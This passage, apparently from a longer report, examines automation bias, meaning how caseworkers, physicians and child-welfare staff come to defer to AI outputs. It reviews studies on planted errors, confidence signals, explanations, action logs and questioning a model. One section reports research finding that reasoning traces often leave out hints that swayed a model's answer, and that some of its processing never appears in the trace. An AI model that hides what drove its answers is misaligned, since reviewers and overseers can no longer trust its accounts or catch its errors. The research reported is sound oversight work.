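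### How a careful reviewer comes to sign

The caseworker sees the word "refused" before he reads the file. He then checks whether the file supports the refusal, and a second job would explain the payroll entry. Had he read the file first, he might have wondered whose job it was. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. The researchers hadn't expected the pattern to be so clear in experienced clinicians. Physicians deferred especially strongly when explanations written by a language model came first.

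The caseworker's experience of the system also gives him less reason to check. Suppose a check takes effort k, exposes an existing error with probability h, and prevents harm A when it does. If the system's error rate is e, checking is worthwhile when e·h·A > k. With h at 60%, the harm has to be about 17 times the effort of a check when the system errs in 10% of cases, and about 83 times when it errs in 2%. So some decline in checking is reasonable as a system improves. But the caseworker makes the effort, while the claimant suffers the harm. He also has to estimate e from memory, where every error he missed counts as a success, so the less he checks, the more accurate the system seems to him.

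Reviewers may come to trust a system after only a few correct outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying them, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Ten correct answers are weak evidence of reliability, because a system that errs in one case out of five will get ten in a row right about 11% of the time. But all the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment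 can't show how much of the drop those suggestions caused.

As the system improves, errors also become too rare to keep anyone alert. A caseworker who handles thirty files a day meets a wrong one roughly every other day if the error rate is 2%, and about once in seventeen working days if it is 0.2%. He learns that odd-looking files usually turn out to be fine, so he needs stronger evidence before he investigates one. In signal detection theory, this is a higher threshold, and it lowers his hit rate, the share of errors he catches. We learn little about this step from experiments on doctors, because researchers plant errors in a third or half of the cases to get enough data. A caseworker who has seen no errors for weeks could miss a larger share of them than the doctors in those experiments did.

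Language models can also make errors harder to notice. A colleague's careless draft often looks careless, with a missing date or two sentences that don't agree, but a model's letter about the wrong woman's job can be as polished as its letter about the right one. A reviewer who used to rely on such signs would lose sensitivity. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. A randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), comes close to a direct test. Misleading AI explanations reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over no explanation at all. An experiment would have to present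 the same wrong content in both smooth and clumsy prose to isolate the effect of fluency.

According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, users are also more likely to defer to an output when it is harder to check independently. A payroll record that a caseworker can open with one click is therefore a better safeguard than one they must request from another department.

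### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether trained users still accept a language model's mistakes. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with access to ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and the usual reference sources.

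A random half of the physicians could see the unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put seeded errors into three of the six. These are known mistakes placed among real outputs to see whether the reviewer catches them. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes them as subtle but clinically significant errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify. Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

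Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to. Under the scoring rules, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces from the registry, a participant earned 18 points for naming the most accurate diagnosis as the most likely one and 9 for naming a reasonable alternative. Each plausible diagnosis, relevant finding or sensible next step earned at most one point. Accepting a wrong diagnosis therefore lost a participant far more points than overlooking a finding.

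| Measure | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −11.6 points | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −14.4 points | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The raw difference is one group's average score minus the other's, and the adjusted difference comes from a statistical model of the scores. Both cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the raw drop in score on the flawed cases was about 23 points. The drop was probably larger among physicians who read the flawed advice, since it couldn't mislead those who never opened it. Scores also varied much more in the group with errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, against 19.7), as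 one would expect if many answers stayed good while others scored much lower.

The result suggests that a training course alone will not solve the problem. Every participant had received the training, so the result doesn't show whether it helped, and untrained physicians might have done worse.

The trial also does not show that physicians would have been better off without ChatGPT, because both groups had access to it. It compares partly sabotaged help with ordinary help. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial in Pakistan that did include a group without a language model. Of the 58 physicians who completed it, those with access scored 71.4% on average and those without it 42.6%. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Comparing the 42.6% with the 73.3% for flawed advice can't establish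 that flawed advice is better than none, because different people took part in the two trials and the cases may have differed in difficulty. Teng and colleagues did have a no-explanation baseline, and students did worse with misleading explanations than with none.

There is less evidence from actual clinics, but it is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assessment. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the two sets apart, and the notes didn't differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. The physicians evidently weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. But comparing whole sets of notes can easily miss a few accepted errors, and it can't detect deference if the chatbot mostly wrote what the physicians would have written anyway.

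### Would a colleague's mistake do the same damage?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the 2025 trial measured the effect of wrong information, which would be the same whatever the source. A physician who hears a wrong diagnosis from a senior colleague may also do worse, but that wouldn't be automation bias. The trial can't rule out their explanation because no group received the same errors from a person.

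An experiment that could answer it would give physicians identical recommendations under two labels. Some physicians would read that the advice came from ChatGPT, others that it came from a colleague with the same record of accuracy. Under each label, some of the advice would be right and some wrong. If S is the average score in each condition, the deciding quantity is:

D = (S for right AI advice − S for wrong AI advice) − (S for right colleague's advice − S for wrong colleague's advice)

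If D is close to zero, Zwaan and colleagues are right. If it is clearly positive, wrong advice misleads physicians more when they think it comes from a machine than when they think it comes from a person. Every physician would have to read the advice, because otherwise one label might do more damage just by getting more of them to open it. Adding a fifth group that receives no advice would show how much harm the wrong advice does in absolute terms.

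A 2021 experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues came close to this design. Physicians received advice about chest X-rays, all of it written by human experts but some of it labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, an article about the experiment, reports that physicians couldn't effectively filter out inaccurate advice. This favours the objection, although the study predates ChatGPT and didn't test what effect a language model's fluent prose would add.

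The choice of remedy depends on whether labelling wrong information as AI output changes how much it misleads people. If it misleads them equally whoever supplies it, warnings about AI don't address the problem, and the reviewer needs independent evidence, meaning information about the case that doesn't come from the system. If the label matters, changing what reviewers believe about the machine could help. Even if the label makes no difference, an office has a reason to worry more about the machine than about a bad colleague, because one faulty matching rule can put the same mistake in front of every caseworker at once.

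### When outcomes contradict the machine

The physicians in Qazi's trial never learned how their patients fared. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments, with 223 physicians in total, to test whether reviewers who do see results find out that a system is wrong.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw at once whether the patient recovered. The labels were unrelated to how patients responded to the drug. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug was useless, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it.

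At the end, the participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct answer, which Vinas and colleagues define as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it, was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Share given the drug, "high" label | Share given the drug, "low" label | Rated effectiveness, "high" | Rated effectiveness, "low" | Correct rating for both |
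|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works equally for all | 89% | 56% | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug works for nobody | 78% | 37% | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the labels led physicians to withhold a drug from patients it would have helped. In the second, physicians gave out an ineffective drug and believed it worked. Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable, or who had a more positive attitude to AI in general, weren't significantly more influenced by its labels, though Vinas and colleagues measured this only in the first experiment.

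The physicians had some reason to believe the groups differed. In the first experiment, a typical participant treated about 27 patients labeled "high" and 17 labeled "low". With so few patients, chance will often produce a gap of 14 percentage points between the two recovery rates, so one participant's data couldn't firmly rule out a real difference. A sensible person who trusted the labels at first might have continued to trust them somewhat.

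Chance doesn't explain the ratings in the second experiment, where a typical participant treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated. That was enough to see that the drug was far less effective than its rating of 68 out of 100. Participants probably looked only at treated patients. The ratings for the "high" group are close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered. Someone who ignores the untreated patients will rate a useful drug and a useless one the same if the same share of treated patients recover. People can make this mistake without a machine, but it doesn't explain the lower ratings for the "low" group, whose treated patients recovered just as often.

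Vinas and colleagues accept that the doctors' behaviour may have been partly reasonable. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have strong reasons not to, and these doctors knew nothing else about the disease or how the system had been tested. The study also relied on the profession that participants reported on a recruitment platform. No group received labels from a human, so Zwaan's objection applies here too. The objection has some support, because in 2025 the same researchers found the same pattern among ordinary internet users when the instructions didn't explicitly attribute the classification to AI.

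Caseworkers in a benefit office have less opportunity to learn from outcomes than the physicians in this experiment, who saw the result of every decision within seconds. A caseworker usually finds out that a refusal was wrong only if the claimant appeals, so when wrongly refused claimants give up, the system looks more accurate than it is.

### Colour signals on doubtful outputs

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They used a nudge, a change in how choices appear that leaves people free to choose. The top of the panel showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical test questions, to remind them that it makes mistakes. Next to each recommendation, a traffic light and a number showed how far to trust that answer.

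The signal came from three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which each rated their confidence in the recommendation. According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the signal was red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. A reviewer with limited time could focus on the red cases. Unlike a general reminder to be careful, the signal differs from case to case, so it can improve the reviewer's sensitivity if it tends to turn red on wrong answers.

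Qazi and colleagues had 72 AI-trained physicians each assess six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Physicians who also saw a nudge, made up of an accuracy figure and a traffic light, scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide, and because the figure and the traffic light always appeared together, it is impossible to tell which of them helped.

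The average also combines flawed and sound cases, so it doesn't show how often the nudge led physicians to reject good advice. They might have gained about 15 points on the flawed cases with no change on the sound ones, or gained 20 on the flawed cases and lost 5 on the sound ones. Because half the cases in the trial were flawed, both patterns would produce the same average. In an office where the system errs in 2% of cases, the first would raise the average score by 0.3 points and the second would lower it by 4.5. An office should find out which pattern to expect before it adopts the lights.

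Tests with planted errors may also overstate how well this remedy works. A planted error alters a correct recommendation, and other models have a good chance of noticing the change. A natural error may come from a gap that all the models share, in which case the light can turn green on a wrong answer and give the reviewer a second reason to sign. The caseworker's namesake case could easily be an example, since a second model that reads only the matched record will rate the refusal as reasonable.

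### Deciding first, and waiting

Another approach is to hide the output until the reviewer has recorded his own view. The output then can't shape his first reading of the file, and he can see any disagreement between it and his view. This also gives some protection against omission errors, because he has to search the file without the machine's help.

Reviewers who decide first still listen to good advice. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) had 50 US physicians watch a video of a patient with chest pain and answer questions about risk and treatment. The physicians then saw advice from GPT-4 and could reconsider. Many changed their answers, and accuracy improved. But the study didn't compare this order with giving the advice first, so it doesn't show that deciding first protects reviewers from bad advice.

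Recording an opinion first does not guarantee that the reviewer will defend it. The radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* judged mammograms before seeing an AI's output. When they then changed a rating, they sometimes said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, which is a good reason. In other cases they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI, and they had no new finding to point to.

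Deciding first uses up the time that the machine was supposed to save, which varies by job. In the earlier trial in Pakistan, physicians took about ten minutes a case with or without the language model, so the model saved them little time. A caseworker who now signs a refusal in one minute would need much longer. Reviewers may also reject good advice because they have already committed to an answer. Physicians who worked without a model in the Pakistan trial scored only 42.6%, which suggests that many first answers would be worth changing.

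A forced delay is a milder version of the same idea. The software withholds the recommendation or disables the "sign" button for a fixed time, so that the reviewer can think before acting. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested both remedies in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced agreement with wrong recommendations, compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which is a problem for an office whose staff can find ways around them.

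A delay gives the caseworker time to check the payroll record but no reason to do so. Thirty seconds on each of 1,000 files adds up to more than eight hours. If the system errs in 2% of cases and the delay raises the share of errors he catches from 60% to 70%, the office catches two more wrongful decisions. That may be worth the time when the mistake is an eviction but not when it is a misspelt street name, so it makes more sense to delay only the decisions that would be hardest to undo.

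### Telling reviewers to be careful

Warnings are the easiest remedy to add and probably the most common. A line such as "AI can make mistakes" is meant to make reviewers more suspicious, but it can't help them tell right outputs from wrong ones because it appears in the same words on both. At best, it makes them more willing to override outputs, so they catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs. If they have learned to ignore the warning, it won't have this effect either.

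Direct evidence on warnings alone is scarce. In the nudge trial, the standard safety warnings stayed on the screen even when the light was green, so the trial couldn't isolate their effect. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits before working on cases with a chatbot. They still didn't reliably distinguish its helpful influence from its harmful one. Vinas and colleagues suspect that their physicians would have taken the recovery rates more seriously if the instructions had described the AI system as experimental. They didn't test this, but such a label would at least give the reviewer specific information about the system. A notice that the system confuses people who share a name would be more useful to a caseworker, because he would then know to compare the dates of birth.

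## What explanations and records let a reviewer check

The caseworker can't tell from the refusal alone whether it is right. The office could show him a confidence score, such as "91% certain", or the factors that counted for and against the claimant. If a language model processed the file, it could cite the documents behind its conclusion. He might also see its reasoning trace, the text it wrote while working towards an answer. If an AI agent handled the claim, there may be a log of its actions.

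An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output, and plausible if it convinces its reader. Suppose the system refused the claim largely because of the claimant's postcode, but the explanation mentions only her second job. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but useless. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives the example of the raw numbers inside a model, which describe it perfectly but don't help a person predict what it will do.

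The caseworker also needs an explanation that leads him to something he can compare with the case. "Second job at a bakery, payroll record of 3 March" does this, because he can open the record and find another woman's date of birth. He can then correct the refusal even if the explanation is unfaithful and the postcode really drove the decision. But the explanation would then hide the effect of the postcode, which would continue to influence other claims, including those where the payroll record is accurate.

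### Confidence scores, factors and sources

A caseworker can use confidence scores to decide which refusals to check first, but not to find out what might be wrong with them. Even this works only if wrong decisions tend to get lower scores. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people a language model's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, each verdict with a certainty score. Participants could use the verdict or ask for more research. The researchers had chosen the claims so that verdicts with high scores were right no more often than those with low scores. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and only 47% of the low-certainty ones. They had no way of knowing that the scores were uninformative, and a caseworker would have no way of knowing either if the office had never compared the system's scores with its errors.

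When the score is a simple sum of points, a list of factors shows exactly how it was calculated. For a more complex model, the list is usually an approximation produced by a separate method. Either way, an entry such as "jobs: 2" gives the caseworker a fact to check, but the list won't help him find facts the system never considered, such as hardship that no database records.

Cited sources are useful because a reviewer can open them, even though they don't describe what happened inside the model. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious language model. The researchers varied whether the model's answer was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it included clickable sources. Sources made participants more likely to rely on right answers and less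 likely to rely on wrong ones.

But people may trust a citation without reading it. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier question-answering experiment in which sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, although participants clicked on them only 22–28% of the time. They suspect that the credibility of the sources, which the experimenters had vetted, influenced participants more than the contents did. If so, a citation could be just as reassuring when the document doesn't support the answer. Language models do sometimes cite inaccurate or invented sources. In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen as the verdict, one click away. There, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

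### Whether explanations improve decisions

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) paired people with an AI about as accurate as they were. On three datasets, the pairs did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations didn't increase the gain. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

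Fok and Weld (2023) proposed a reason for such results in *In Search of Verifiability*: an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. A caseworker can check a benefit calculation set out line by line by redoing each line, but can't check a decision from the statement that a claimant "resembles earlier fraud cases", even if that accurately describes how the system reached it. Fok and Weld argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation looks like, so explanations will usually be less useful than hoped.

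Several newer experiments measured responses to right and wrong outputs separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice, with or without a written explanation, from an AI that combined several kinds of data. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people who had finished high school to judge a model's answers to maths, physics and chemistry exam problems that most of them couldn't solve. Each person judged four right and four wrong answers. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw the reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. In one study from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test.

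| Experiment and type of explanation | Right outputs accepted, without | Right outputs accepted, with | Wrong outputs rejected, without | Wrong outputs rejected, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*: written explanation | 69.9% | 74.6% | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Warren and colleagues: reasons for the verdict | 72.8% | 76.1% | 64.5% | 60.5% |
| Warren and colleagues: reasons for the certainty score | 72.8% | 71.4% | 64.5% | 67.9% |
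| Palod and colleagues: argument for the answer | 60.4% | 74.0% | 45.8% | 42.0% |
| Palod and colleagues: reasoning trace | 60.4% | 75.0% | 45.8% | 46.0% |
| Palod and colleagues: summary of the trace | 60.4% | 66.0% | 45.8% | 49.0% |
| Palod and colleagues: arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 45.8% | 53.1% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*: model's explanation, LSAT | 62.5% | 89.2% | 27.5% | 47.5% |

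For the LSAT, "rejected" means the participant answered correctly despite the AI's wrong answer. Warren and colleagues counted any request for more research as a rejection.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports the usual pattern. With explanations, people accepted right advice significantly more often. They also overrode wrong advice slightly less often, but that difference could be chance. If those rates held in an office where the system errs in 2% of cases, the explanations would prevent about 46 mistaken overrides per 1,000 cases and let through half an extra error. Overall accuracy would improve, but the caseworker would be no better at finding wrongful refusals, which is what the office needs him to do.

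People who saw the reasoning trace accepted more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones, which doesn't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right. The results for the one-sided argument fit that conclusion better. The researchers favour showing arguments for and against, and people who saw both rejected wrong answers more often, by seven points. But each group had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each, so a difference of that size could easily be chance.

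The same experiment gives a good reason not to ask reviewers which explanations they like. Participants rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer more often than any other explanation, although a different model had written it after the answer was produced. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found a reasoning trace helpful and 36% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%).

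The LSAT study is the clearest success. Its figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. Participants who saw only its answers were right on 48.5%, but those who read its explanations were right on 72.5%, so they must have done more than defer to it. Fok and Weld's argument plausibly explains this, because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it and a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. However, explanations written by experts should have been at least as easy to check, and participants who read those were right on only 55.5%, so ease of checking can't fully explain the result.

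Reviewers may also read an explanation instead of the evidence. In Warren's experiment, 83% of participants without a written explanation opened all the evidence documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Opening fewer documents didn't measurably harm their decisions, perhaps because they went back to the documents when an explanation seemed weak. Some reported that comparing the explanation with the documents helped them spot errors in the AI's logic. A caseworker who had only a paragraph about undeclared income couldn't make that comparison.

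Kim and colleagues found that participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained contradictory statements, as 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. But a wrong explanation can also be consistent, in which case a reviewer doesn't have this clue.

### What reasoning traces leave out

A reasoning trace seems more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards, because the model produces it on the way to the answer. Ideally, researchers would check whether a trace is faithful by comparing it with the model's internal processing, but that processing is hard to interpret. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), they usually look for inconsistent behaviour instead. For example, a model may give the same answer to two questions that logically require opposite answers, and justify it differently each time. Models trained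 to reason at length before answering did this less than others, but they weren't entirely faithful.

Another method is to plant a hint. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) describes their results and repeats the test on other models. In Young's version, a model first answers a multiple-choice question without help, then answers it again with a hint towards a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it is correct. If the model switches to that answer, Young counts the hint as having influenced the model. The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint.

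In Anthropic's study, when the models used a hint to reach an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long trace isn't evidence of a faithful one. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

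Young tested 12 models that their developers have released for anyone to run. Across 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer, the traces acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%, but this doesn't show that models have become more likely to disclose hints since 2025. Young attributes the rise to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A second way of classifying the same traces gave an overall rate of 82.6%, so the percentages depend on the test as well as the models.

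The differences between hints may be more useful to a reviewer. Models acknowledged information from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim that they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time. The last figure may be too low, because that hint changed relatively few answers and some of the changes could be coincidences. Still, it suggests that if a note in the welfare office's file says a colleague refused the same claimant last year, the note could sway the model without appearing in its trace.

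The caseworker may not see the trace anyway. Young compared the traces with the final answers that users read, using a rougher keyword search, and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, mentions of the hint appeared in 93% of traces and in none of the answers. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of the traces, which could also omit the hint's influence.

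Some of a model's processing never appears in the trace. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), researchers gave models filler, text that contributes no reasoning of its own, before they answered. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another. GPT-5.2 gained three points on the first task and lost two on the second, so the effect varies widely between models. Where filler improves the answers, the model has done useful processing that a reviewer couldn't have seen in the trace. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

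Training may be part of the cause. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes research in which rewarding models only for correct answers lowered the faithfulness of their reasoning by 10 to 14 points without making them less accurate. Buyers also can't easily look up how faithful a particular model's reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) identified five indicators that developers should publish, including scores on a range of faithfulness tests. It found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published only some of the five.

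An incomplete explanation can still be informative, though. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures this by having a second model predict how the first will answer slightly altered questions, with and without the first model's explanation. The measure, called simulatability gain, is simple:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The researchers conclude that models' explanations help predict how the models behave. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites less encouraging work from 2023, in which people found such explanations very convincing, but how convincing the explanations were did not correlate with how well they helped people predict the model. The results don't strictly conflict, because the researchers' newer study used models as the predictors and tested whether explanations help at all.

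The contents of a trace are better evidence for the caseworker than its omissions. He has a ground for contesting the refusal if the trace includes a high fraud rate for the claimant's postcode, but he can't conclude that the postcode played no part just because the trace leaves it out.

### Logs of actions

A log records an agent's actions but not its reasons for them. If the software that carries out the actions also writes the log, the log's accuracy doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. A caseworker reviewing the case can see that the agent opened the payroll record at 10:02, stopped the payment at 10:03 and never opened the claimant's identity document. He can then follow up on the unopened document. But if the agent had opened it, the log wouldn't show whether it compared the dates of birth.

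A trace might fill that gap. Davies and Bearman argue that access to the trace is worth having only if it helps a monitor catch more harmful behaviour than the actions alone would reveal, and they want developers to publish the difference. They are writing about systems that watch agents for dangerous behaviour, but the welfare office could usefully make the same comparison. It could plant errors in some of an agent's cases and see whether caseworkers who get the trace as well as the log find more of them. Another limitation of a log is that the reviewer reads it only after the action, whereas an approval prompt comes before it.

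### Child-welfare staff who departed from wrong scores

All of these materials come from the system or describe it. A fault in a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see what staff do when they also have independent evidence. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the county's hotline workers, who decide whether the county should investigate reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The workers call a decision to investigate "screening in" the report.

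In August 2016, the county gave workers a tool that condensed hundreds of items of administrative data into a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's score for the risk of being placed in care outside the home was 18 or more, the tool marked the report as a "mandatory screen-in". A worker could still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

The tool then began to show some wrong scores, mainly because some live database queries wrongly returned zeros. Parts of a family's history could therefore drop out of the calculation. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later used data up to December 2017 to compare each displayed score with the one the model should have produced.

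The workers took notice of the tool but didn't follow it blindly. After its introduction, they screened in 71% of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, compared with 58% of similar reports before. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. The displayed score made almost no difference for reports that should have had the mandatory label, which workers were as likely to screen in even when the score was more than 12 points too low.

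They were less good at resisting scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 34% of all reports that carried the mandatory label, and 43% of those that carried it by mistake. Below the mandatory level, they treated overstated scores much like correct ones. One reason might be that missing a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit, so a high score is riskier to ignore.

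A "wrong" score here means one that differs from the model's intended score, which could itself be inaccurate for the family. But outcomes after the investigations suggest that the workers were responding to real risk. Among screened-in reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county later provided services in more than half of those with understated scores and in 15% of the others.

The workers had information that the score lacked. They had the call, in which somebody described what was happening to the child, and they could open the county's records directly, which still showed the family history that the faulty queries had missed. The call was fully independent of the tool. The records were only partly independent, because the tool drew on the same data, but the workers could read them without relying on the faulty queries. Direct access wouldn't help if a record itself were false.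 If the payroll record in the welfare office had the wrong date of birth, the caseworker would have to ask the employer or the claimant.

The workers could do this without knowing that a score was wrong. A worker who heard an alarming call could send an investigator regardless of the score. Workers could protect individual children this way while the fault went on producing wrong scores for others. The tool didn't explain its scores or show the values it had used. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing those values might have helped the workers find the fault, but might also have discouraged them from opening the original records, as the explanations did in Warren's experiment.

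The study used past decisions, so it can't separate the effects of the call, the records and the time workers had to read them. Experience may also have mattered, since these workers had learned to judge reports before there was a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people who joined afterwards would do as well.

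## What questioning the model can and cannot reveal

The hotline workers in Allegheny County could compare a wrong score with the phone call and the county's records, but they couldn't question the tool. A caseworker whose office uses a language model can ask it, "Are you sure this claimant has a second job?" Suppose the model replies that it has checked the payroll record again and the refusal is correct. This exchange is a check only if the model tends to answer differently when its refusal is wrong, though it feels like one either way.

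### When a reply counts as evidence

A reply is evidence for the model's answer only if the model is more likely to give it when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the size of the effect. If the odds are the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, then:

odds after the reply = odds before it × (share of right answers that get this reply ÷ share of wrong answers that get it)

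Suppose, using invented figures, that a model is right 75% of the time, so the odds are 3 to 1. When the caseworker asks whether it is sure, it says yes in 95% of the cases where it is right and 85% of those where it is wrong. A yes therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, and raises the chance that the model is right from 75% to 77%. If he instead uses a check outside the conversation that 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong answers pass, a pass multiplies the odds by 4.75 and raises the chance to 93%.

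The difference is larger still for a reviewer who acts on the result. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases, this model gets 250 wrong. When the reviewer asks whether it is sure, it withdraws about 38 of those wrong answers and about 38 of the 750 right ones. If he overrides every withdrawn answer, he introduces as many errors as he corrects, and accuracy stays at 75%. If he instead overrides the answers that fail the outside check, he corrects 200 errors and introduces 38, which raises accuracy to about 91%.

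Asking ten times doesn't solve the problem, because replies within one conversation aren't independent. Ten independent reassurances would raise the chance to about 90%, but the model produces each reply from the conversation so far, so once it has defended the refusal, it is more likely to defend it again.

Asking the model to check itself is nevertheless common advice. Boston Consulting Group recommends asking "Are you sure your answer is factually correct?" and suggests that this often exposes fabricated details. This may work if the model withdraws false claims much more often than true ones, but the caseworker can't tell from a single exchange whether his model does. Somebody has to test the question on cases with known answers. Asking the model for its reasons has a similar weakness, since the reasons it gives may not be what produced the answer.

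### Cross-examining a model that is usually right

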